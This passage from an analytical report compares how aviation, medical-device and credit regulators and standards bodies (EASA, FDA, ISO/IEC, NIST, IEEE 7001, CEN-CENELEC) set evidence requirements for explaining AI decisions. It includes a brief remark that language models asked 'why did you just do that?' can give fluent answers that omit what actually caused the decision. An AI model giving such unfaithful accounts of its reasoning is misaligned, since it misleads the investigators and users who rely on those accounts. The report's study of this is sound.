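The other objectives cover what EASA calls operational explainability, for the people using the system at the time. The applicant decides which outputs need an explanation and presents each explanation clearly and unambiguously. The amount of detail should suit the task and the user's expertise, and the timing should suit the urgency. Users should be able to ask for more detail. The applicant also has to ensure the explanation is valid, using measurements or an estimate of its uncertainty.

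The controller in the example might have ten seconds to use an explanation. "Converging traffic, two minutes" could be enough, while a ranked list of inputs would be useful only after the shift. Ward and Habli's pattern addresses similar points in its claims about fidelity, time, audience and format. EASA adds that the recipient should be able to use the explanation to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate, which Ward and Habli leave to the wider safety case.

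A developer could test this with controllers in a simulator, much as in the study of triage nurses, but the objective doesn't specify how many bad suggestions the controllers must catch. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, similarly complains that EASA sets objectives for defining a model's operating conditions, but no regulatory guidance yet covers the tools and methods for meeting them.

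Developers are already building products of this kind. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker says the crew should be able to trace the system's reasoning. That is a design aim, and a conference demonstration can't show whether a tired crew would spot a mistake in the reasoning.

The proposals scale the evidence to the system's role. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that requirements will depend on how much authority the AI has and how much it affects safety. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

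| Level | What the AI does | Who might need an explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automates information without any link to decisions | Probably nobody |
| 1 | Assists a person | The person deciding |
| 2 | Acts alongside a person who oversees it | The person overseeing |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Perhaps a remote supervisor |

EASA defines the levels, and the last column is an inference from them. The June 2026 draft concept paper is the first to cover Level 3. In announcing it, EASA (2026) notes that the human user may not be present during a Level 3 operation. An explanation on a cockpit display does not help when no one is there to read it, so most of the evidence of explainability would have to come from the engineers' tests before approval and from the recordings.

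EASA's conference paper also describes a way to reduce the evidence required. An AI tool that an aviation company uses on the ground may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. An engineer who checks every calculation in a maintenance schedule doesn't need to know how the software produced the schedule. But the agency warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

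The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* is a special condition for small aircraft, meaning a set of extra requirements for designs that existing rules don't adequately cover. It draws on EASA's framework, whose four building blocks are explainability, an initial analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the learning process and mitigation of the remaining safety risk. Mitigation matters because explanations and tests may leave part of the system's behaviour unexplained, and other measures are then needed to keep people safe.

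### Medical devices

In June 2024, the medical-device regulators of the US, Canada and the UK published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. According to *The Explainability Trilemma*, the regulators define explainability as how far someone can explain a device's logic in terms that people understand.

The principles work through six questions:

- **Who** needs information: people who use the device, patients, and others such as hospital managers.
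- **Why** they need it: to use the device safely, weigh its risks and notice errors.
- **What** they need: its purpose, place in the clinical workflow, performance, limitations and known biases and, where possible, its logic.
- **Where** it appears: anywhere in the user interface, including screens, alarms, training and labels.
- **When** it arrives: at the stage when it is useful, such as before purchase, during use or after an update.
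- **How** the developer designs it: around the needs of the people who will use it.

The principles call for information on how the model reaches its outputs "when this information is available and easily understood". *The Explainability Trilemma* reads this as a tacit admission that some models have no explanation that is both faithful and simple. It says the regulators come closer to acknowledging this problem than the AI Act or British defence policy does, but offer no method for managing it.

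The qualification is realistic, and it may be safer than requiring an explanation from every device, which would encourage developers to supply plausible plots of unknown fidelity. But a developer that never tried to obtain information about the model's logic could honestly say that none is available. A reviewer should therefore ask the triage developer which methods it tried, what the fidelity tests showed and why it left the explanation out. A good answer would be that it tested three methods and each named the wrong main reason for a fifth of patients.

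Later US guidance comes closer to specifying artefacts. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft recommendations for companies seeking approval of devices that use AI. The draft includes an example model card and a sample public summary containing one, and it discusses how to test whether users understand the information they get. Model cards would make competing products easier for hospitals to compare by presenting the same facts in the same order, but they wouldn't explain an individual patient's score.

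A device can pass review with no explanation of individual results. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, without needing a specialist to interpret them. According to the FDA's published account, the company tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. It correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. Its output is an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in a year. Unlike the retinal system in Ward and Habli's example, it gives the user no tissue map.

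That is reasonable for a screening test. A patient with a positive result sees a specialist, who examines the eye directly and can catch a device error. A patient with a false negative gets no such check until the next test, and a plot explaining why the device found nothing probably wouldn't help a receptionist or a family doctor notice the mistake. This patient depends on the device's measured sensitivity of 87% and on the advice to return in a year. The FDA also required evidence that training prepared staff to use the device, which is closer to a user study than to an explanation.

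Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals may fall outside the FDA's device rules if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on it. The assumption is that a doctor who can see the reasons will catch the mistakes. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people with explanations gave up more of their own correct answers, which gives little support for that assumption. A company that relies on this exemption should test whether professionals review the reasons independently.

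### Why the sectors ask for different evidence

The regulators' requirements differ partly because each audience can do different things with an explanation. A refused borrower can correct a record or apply again, so a few accurate reasons are useful even a month later. A pilot can use an explanation only if it arrives before the decision. A patient with a positive screening result mainly needs to know what to do next.

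The severity of the harm also affects what regulators ask for, but more severe harm doesn't always lead them to demand more explanation. Wrongly refusing a car loan is far less serious than a plane crash, yet the borrower has the clearest right to individual reasons. The US notice rules grew out of a law against discrimination, and the reasons help applicants and regulators detect it. Aviation regulators respond to severe harm mainly by asking for more evidence of every kind, including tests, monitoring and safe ways for a system to fail.

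The most important difference between these sectors may be how much other evidence a developer can collect. A medical-device company can compare its device's results with a specialist's diagnosis. In a test on 200 patients who have the disease, a detection rate of 87% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is precise enough for many decisions.

Aircraft developers can't measure the rate of catastrophic failures this way. EASA's established guidance for large aircraft is that a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A developer would need about three billion failure-free hours to show this, by the same 3/n rule that applies to a sample of explanations with no errors. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours. Engineers therefore have to argue from the design, its tests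 and its backups, and it helps if they know how the system works.

Lenders have plenty of data on whether approved borrowers repay, but they almost never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. If a model wrongly refuses everyone in a certain profession, its record on approved loans could still look excellent. No amount of extra repayment data would reveal the mistake, but a refusal notice that names the profession as the reason might.

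### Whether proven performance can replace an explanation

Some people think regulators should worry less about explanations and more about results. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods are too unreliable to reassure anyone about an individual decision, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

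The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues fits this view. Clinicians did badly with a biased model even when explanations revealed the bias. A trial comparing patients' outcomes with and without the model would have exposed the problem, whatever the clinicians thought of the heat maps.

The usual reply is that a model can perform well by relying on something that won't last, or that its developer would have rejected if they had known about it. In a case from the 1990s, which Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. One readable model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital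 that followed the model might have sent asthma patients home instead.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided it was too risky to use. It might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, and they couldn't inspect it to find out. More testing on past records would not have helped, because those records contained the pattern too. A randomised trial could have revealed the danger, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care.

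Aspirin is also more stable than a model. A tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can change with the patients, the scanner or a software update. A trial of one version in ten clinics is therefore weaker evidence about a later version in an eleventh. Advocates of performance evidence can answer that developers should keep measuring accuracy, which is often possible for screening devices. It is harder when the right answer takes years to emerge or, as with refused loans, never emerges.

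The asthma case is evidence for giving explanations to developers and reviewers, who have time to go through a model's reasons and know which ones would be dangerous. It is much weaker evidence for showing a plot to a busy clinician. Finding the fault also depended on having a model that people could read directly. A SHAP plot of the neural network might have revealed or missed the same fault, so a developer would need to know how faithfully the plot represents the network before relying on it.

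Evidence that a model performs well also cannot replace an explanation that a person is owed. A lender could prove that its model predicts defaults better than any rival model, and a refused applicant would still not know that the late payments belonged to someone with a similar name. Similarly, if a large trial showed that the triage model reduced deaths in the waiting room, the hospital would have a strong reason to use it, and nurses would have good reason to follow its scores. But a patient who had waited four hours because somebody typed the wrong heart rate would still need to know which reading had lowered her priority.

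## Proposed standards for explainability evidence

Instead of writing its own tests, a hospital buying the triage model could ask the developer to follow a technical standard. Some standards only define terms, list the information a developer should disclose, or set out a process. Stricter ones require specific tests, and the strictest also set a passing score. Most published standards on explainability don't set a passing score, so they give the hospital no agreed basis for rejecting an explanation that does badly.

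### Shared terms and lists of information

TS 6254, which ISO/IEC published in September 2025, is mainly a vocabulary and a classification of explanation methods. It sorts the methods by properties such as the expertise of the audience and the form and depth of the explanation. According to its introduction, organisations can use the methods to comply with regulation, but using a listed method doesn't show that it worked. The triage developer could pick SHAP from the list and still produce plots that are wrong or unreadable.

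The March 2025 ISO/IEC draft also defines two qualities that a developer could measure. Behavioural accuracy is how well the outcomes reached by following an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Simulatability is people's ability to apply the stated criteria in their heads and arrive at the system's output. A forward-simulation test with nurses would measure simulatability. The draft's stated scope is to describe methods and guide the choice between them, so a hospital would have to decide for itself how many correct predictions are enough.

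A separate standard, ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, covers disclosure. It lists information to disclose about a system's context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets. One item is a comparison with alternative systems, where the triage developer could report how much accuracy it gained by choosing an opaque model over a readable one. Using the same headings would help a hospital compare two products. But a developer could fill in every heading truthfully without finding out whether a nurse understands any of it.

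The US standards agency took a different approach four years earlier. In Interagency Report 8312, NIST (2021) proposed four principles for explainable AI:

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs and processes.
- **Meaningful:** individual users can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
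- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Separating the second principle from the third stops a developer from using a successful study with nurses to make up for a failed fidelity test. Under the fourth principle, which most definitions of explainability leave out, if the triage developer trained its model only on adults, the model should decline to score a child rather than produce a score with a convincing explanation. A reviewer could check this by submitting children's records. The principles don't specify how accurate an explanation must be or how much confidence is enough.

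### IEEE 7001 and its levels

IEEE 7001, from the engineering association IEEE, is the closest to a checkable standard. It applies to all autonomous systems, from robots to loan software. IEEE published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022), lists it as active and offers it free of charge (IEEE, 2021).

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) helped write the draft standard they describe in *IEEE P7001*. The draft has separate transparency scales, each from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each level describes a feature, and the assessor checks whether it is demonstrably present.

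Suppose a patient collapses after four hours in the waiting room, and an investigator wants to know why the model gave them a low priority. A general duty to keep adequate records would leave the hospital and the investigator to argue about what "adequate" means. Article 12 of the AI Act, for example, requires automatic logs but sets no minimum contents for most systems. The table gives the draft's levels for accident investigators, in Winfield and colleagues' abbreviated wording for robots, and a possible equivalent for the triage model.

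| Level | Draft requirement for a robot | Possible equivalent for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident | A replay of the queue as the nurse saw it |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions | A time-stamped log of readings, nurses' commands and scores |
| 3 | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | The log also records each change in the order of patients |
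| 4 | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions | The log also gives the reason for each change |
| 5 | Investigators get tools for visualising the log | A viewer that shows how the queue changed and why |

To check level 2, an assessor could enter a test patient, change the heart rate, have a nurse overrule the score and then ask for the log. If the nurse's action is missing from it, the system fails. Two assessors should reach the same result with this test, but they might disagree if asked whether the records were "adequate".

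The check is less conclusive at level 4, because the assessor can see that the log contains a reason but not whether it is the real one. The draft defines transparency as honest information, so a false reason shouldn't count, but the assessor would need a fidelity test to detect one. The drafters disagreed about whether a plain log is enough or people need an interpretation of it. An interpretation is easier to use, but the system that generates it can introduce errors.

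Language models have made this weakness more serious. Level 3 for users calls for a function that answers "why did you just do that?" In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered such a function beyond the state of the art in robotics. A developer can now easily show that the function exists by adding a language model that answers in fluent prose. Showing that its answers are true is much harder, and the cue tests show that they can omit what caused the decision.

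The standard also does not specify which level a system needs. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so a suitable user manual alone could make a robot compliant. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want developers to report the level for each group. They recommend choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment, which examines the harms a system might do to people, including psychological harm and loss of privacy.

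Their fictional maker of a hospital cleaning robot chooses level 3 for accident investigators. It justifies leaving out the reasons required at level 4 on the grounds that the robot has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. The triage developer couldn't give that justification. Requiring developers to explain why a higher level is unnecessary is one of the more useful parts of the process, because it gives reviewers a stated reason to dispute when they might otherwise never notice that a feature is missing.

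### The European standards for the AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements, and technical standards are supposed to define how to meet them in practice, according to the European Commission's research centre, the JRC. Companies don't have to use these standards, but once the EU's Official Journal cites one, products that follow it benefit from a presumption of conformity, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286* (2026), on quality management. Authorities then presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A draft standard doesn't have this effect.

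CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies writing most of these documents, have split those closest to explainability into several parts. The table shows the latest recorded step for each.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 12792 | Types of information to disclose | Published in November 2025 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging events in AI systems | Draft, sent for public comment in November 2025, with publication planned for June 2027 |
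| prEN 18229-1 | Logging requirements for the AI Act | Draft, sent for public comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, open for comment in Germany until October 2026 |

The published document, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792* (2025), is the European adoption of the international list of disclosures. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), is planned for less than six months before the Act's rules for systems like the triage model start to apply, so the developer would have to build its logging before it knew the final text.

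The division of subjects among the parts has also changed during drafting. In March 2026, the record from Serbia's standards body, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), still listed both transparency and human oversight under Part 3. The draft of Part 3 that the German standards body DIN (2026) published for comment in August covered only human oversight.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on transparency, *prEN 18229-2*, is the most likely place for a definition of "sufficiently transparent". It is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance, but neither it nor the draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, is specific to a sector. A standard that covers both hiring software and hospital triage can't reasonably specify how many nurses must notice a wrong score, but it could require every developer to set such a figure before testing, justify it and report the result.

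Germany's national standards body, DIN, has also published *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026), a free 78-page specification. It is not a European harmonised standard, so following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

### Collecting evidence from existing documents

Other proposals would help developers build the assurance case itself. The Alan Turing Institute's shared argument patterns provide claims to make, and its TEA Techniques catalogue lists methods for supporting them. According to *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, the catalogue contains 55 explainability techniques, sorted by type of method and by what they explain. A developer could take a claim about individual scores from a pattern and look up techniques to support it, but would still have to produce the results and keep them up to date.

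Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025), in *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, propose a way to do this with less work. First, a team that includes non-engineers agrees on the goals and claims. Software then gathers evidence from documents the project already keeps, such as model cards, data cards (which describe datasets) and use case cards (which describe who will use a system and for what). It also records the results of new experiments and can update the cards as the system changes. The evidence must be measurable and reproducible.

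The team built the framework for fairness and tried it on FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial news. Its reported accuracy was 0.88 on the original data but only 0.57 on Indian news. The team then investigated why the model had given a positive rating, with 100% confidence, to a report that new car registrations had collapsed by 97%. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" made no difference, so the region didn't seem to be the cause. Removing a sentence about 1.68 million new cars changed the rating to negative. The team concluded that the problem in this case was reliability rather than fairness, recorded the result and flagged it in the project's list of risks.

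This is good evidence about one error, because the team changed the input and reran the model instead of relying on a plot. The case also includes the claim that financial analysts and regulators can easily understand the model's ratings, but the walkthrough doesn't test this with any analysts or regulators. Automated evidence collection can't support that claim if nobody has studied whether they understand the ratings.

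Existing documents may have no place for the results. Google's model card format, as Sabuncuoglu and colleagues describe it, has nine main sections, none of them about explanations. The researchers had to create their own template to record fairness results for different groups. The triage developer would also need to add fields for the explanations' error rate, the patients tested and the date of the last user study.

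With those fields, the software could rerun the fidelity test after each update and mark the claim as unsupported if the error rate exceeded the agreed limit. It couldn't repeat the study with nurses, so an assurance case could look current because its fidelity results were a day old, even though the study had tested a display that the developer had since replaced. The software should therefore show the date and system version beside every piece of evidence.

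### Testing whether records are sufficient

Even a complete set of project documents may not explain what happened to one patient. *DEMM-Bench*, by the independent researcher Oleg Solozobov, tests for this problem in AI agents, which take actions as well as give answers. It uses eight kinds of question about a decision, including who acted, who authorised it, which policy applied, what the decision was based on and which version of the model was running.

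The benchmark has 64 artificial cases. Eight contain complete records. In the other 56, the records have a deliberate fault, such as a missing policy, a missing model version or two conflicting accounts of who acted. Fixed rules determine which questions the remaining records can answer. The benchmark then measures overclaiming:

overclaim rate = cases wrongly called sufficient / all cases judged

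Solozobov compared five simple rules with a scorer that checks each property of the decision separately.

| Rule for calling the records sufficient | Cases called sufficient | Wrongly called sufficient | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace of the system's activity exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A record in a valid format exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger or signed record exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
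| Four kinds of document all exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| The record passes a check designed for its type | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Every necessary property has enough evidence | 8 | 0 | 0% |

These results show how a record can look complete while lacking information an investigator needs. A triage log might be correctly formatted and digitally signed but leave out the model version. An investigator could then prove that nobody had altered the log but could not reproduce the score.

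The percentages don't estimate how often this happens in real organisations, because seven-eighths of the cases were faulty by design. A rule that accepted everything would have had an overclaim rate of 87.5%. The four-document checklist had a rate of zero, accepting only the complete cases, because every faulty case also lacked at least one of the four documents. In practice, a developer could have a model card, an audit trail, a history of the data and a compliance file, none of which recorded the policy in force that day. Solozobov acknowledges this possibility, but the benchmark contains no such case.

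The scorer never overclaimed, but it judged only 288 of 512 properties (56%) correctly. Random guessing would average 50% if each judgement is a choice between sufficient and insufficient. The scorer was least accurate, at 25%, on what action the system was asked or allowed to take. The benchmark and the scorer also share an author and a vocabulary, which could favour the scorer.

A bigger limitation for explainability is that sufficient records can still contain false reasons. The benchmark checks whether the records state what a decision was based on, but it doesn't check whether a language model's stated basis matches its computation, so a developer would also need a fidelity test.

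Deliberately removing evidence is still a useful way to test reviewers. Before relying on its reviewers, a hospital could take 100 complete triage records, remove one necessary item from half of them, and ask the reviewers which records contain enough information to explain the patient's score. Reviewers who accepted most of the incomplete records would probably also accept incomplete records from a developer.

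### Recording what the developer gave up

*The Explainability Trilemma*, in the newsletter *Burden of Proof*, proposes that developers document a trade-off among a model's capability, the simplicity of its explanations and their fidelity. It argues from Rao's theorem that a developer can have any two of these but must relax the third, and that the assurance case should state which one is relaxed and by how much. The case should also state the inputs for which the fidelity claim holds, how the developer will detect a change in those inputs and what role the explanation plays in the decision.

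For the triage model, the entries might read as follows, with invented figures.

| Entry | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| What it relaxed | Fidelity: the plot names the wrong main reason for up to 6% of patients |
| Inputs assumed | Adults at two named hospitals, measured with the current sensors |
| Monitoring | A new test on 1,000 random patients each month, with plots turned off if errors exceed 8% |
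| Role of the explanation | To help nurses notice wrong scores, not to tell patients why they are waiting |

These entries are short, and a reviewer can check them. If the hospital starts admitting children or sending the plots to patients, anyone reading the table can see that the evidence does not cover the new use.

The trilemma is less strict than "pick two" suggests, because the error that Rao's theorem guarantees may never affect a real patient. A developer's explanations might also be both complicated and wrong, and asking only which requirement the developer relaxed could hide this. A better form would require a measurement for each of the three requirements: the model's accuracy compared with a simpler model's, the results of a test with nurses, and the explanations' error rate.

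The proposal also sets no limit on how many explanations can be wrong. A developer could report that 40% of its explanations were wrong and still complete the documentation. Reporting the error rate would be more useful than omitting it, but someone would still have to decide whether 40% was acceptable.

### Three ways to set minimum evidence

A standards body could require a fixed list of artefacts, such as a model card, a fidelity report and a user study. This would make it easy to see what is missing and to compare products. But unless the list also specified results, a developer could meet it with a user study in which most participants failed. The list would also require a user study even when only the developer's own engineers read the explanations.

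A second option is to set minimum evidence according to risk and audience. The table shows what this might look like.

| Audience | Minor harm if the explanation fails | Serious harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and investigators | A fidelity test on recent inputs | The same test repeated by outsiders, plus a known-answer test |
| Staff who act on the output | A small test of whether they can read the display | A randomised study with planted errors |
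| People affected by the decision | A check that changing the stated reason changes the result | The same check, plus a test of whether people can contest wrong decisions |

This avoids much of the wasted work and prevents a developer from using evidence about engineers to support a claim about patients. Deciding which column a system belongs in is difficult. A developer has a reason to describe the possible harm as minor, so a regulator or customer would need to approve the choice. The cells still need pass marks.

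Regulators could instead accept particular methods for each sector, as EASA is starting to do in aviation with its anticipated means of compliance. This makes pass marks easier to set, because the regulator knows the users, the time they have and the consequences of a mistake. A health regulator could specify how to plant errors in a triage study and how many nurses must catch them. But an accepted method may later prove invalid. If a regulator had accepted Guided Backprop for medical images in 2017, it would have had to reconsider a year later, when the method failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Accepting a test is safer than accepting an explanation technique, because regulators can apply the same test to new techniques.

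The best general rule seems to be to set minimum evidence by risk and audience, with sector regulators supplying the tests and pass marks. A fixed list could still help organise the evidence file. For products without a specialist regulator, such as hiring software, the general standard could require the developer to agree a pass mark with an independent assessor before testing.

### Premature standards, cost and gaming

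The most serious objection is that it is too early to standardise evidence. Winfield and colleagues admit that it was difficult to judge what was practical to require because the field was so young. Some of the IEEE draft's higher levels depended on techniques that nobody could yet readily apply. A standard that names the wrong test could also do more harm than no standard, because developers would have a legal reason to keep using that test.

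Europe's rush to finish its AI standards adds to this risk. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard can skip its final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. The two bodies will then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If the transparency standard takes this route, a flaw that a nurses' union points out during the enquiry could still appear in the first published version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the fast track could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

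Waiting would also cause problems, because the Act's requirements will apply whether or not the standards are good, and without any standards each developer would have to guess what an authority will accept. The case for waiting is also much stronger for explanation techniques than for tests with people. Measuring whether a nurse notices a planted error will still make sense if something replaces SHAP. A standards body could therefore specify the study design now, leave the choice of technique open and set a date for reviewing the pass marks.

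Cost is a reasonable objection to demanding the same evidence from everyone. TS 6254 costs 204 Swiss francs and 12792 costs 181, which may deter a patient group that wants to check what a hospital has promised. Studies with nurses cost far more, but scaling the evidence to the risk would spare developers of low-risk products that expense. Hospitals that use the same model and display for similar patients could also share the main study.

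Developers could also game any fixed test, for example by tuning explanations to score well on a published fidelity measure or by training nurses on the errors they know will be in the study. Standards bodies can publish the method but keep the test cases secret. An outside assessor could choose the patients and plant the errors after the developer has submitted its final version, then combine the study with a different kind of fidelity test. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to challenge an unfair result, so the assessor should release the cases afterwards and use new ones next time.
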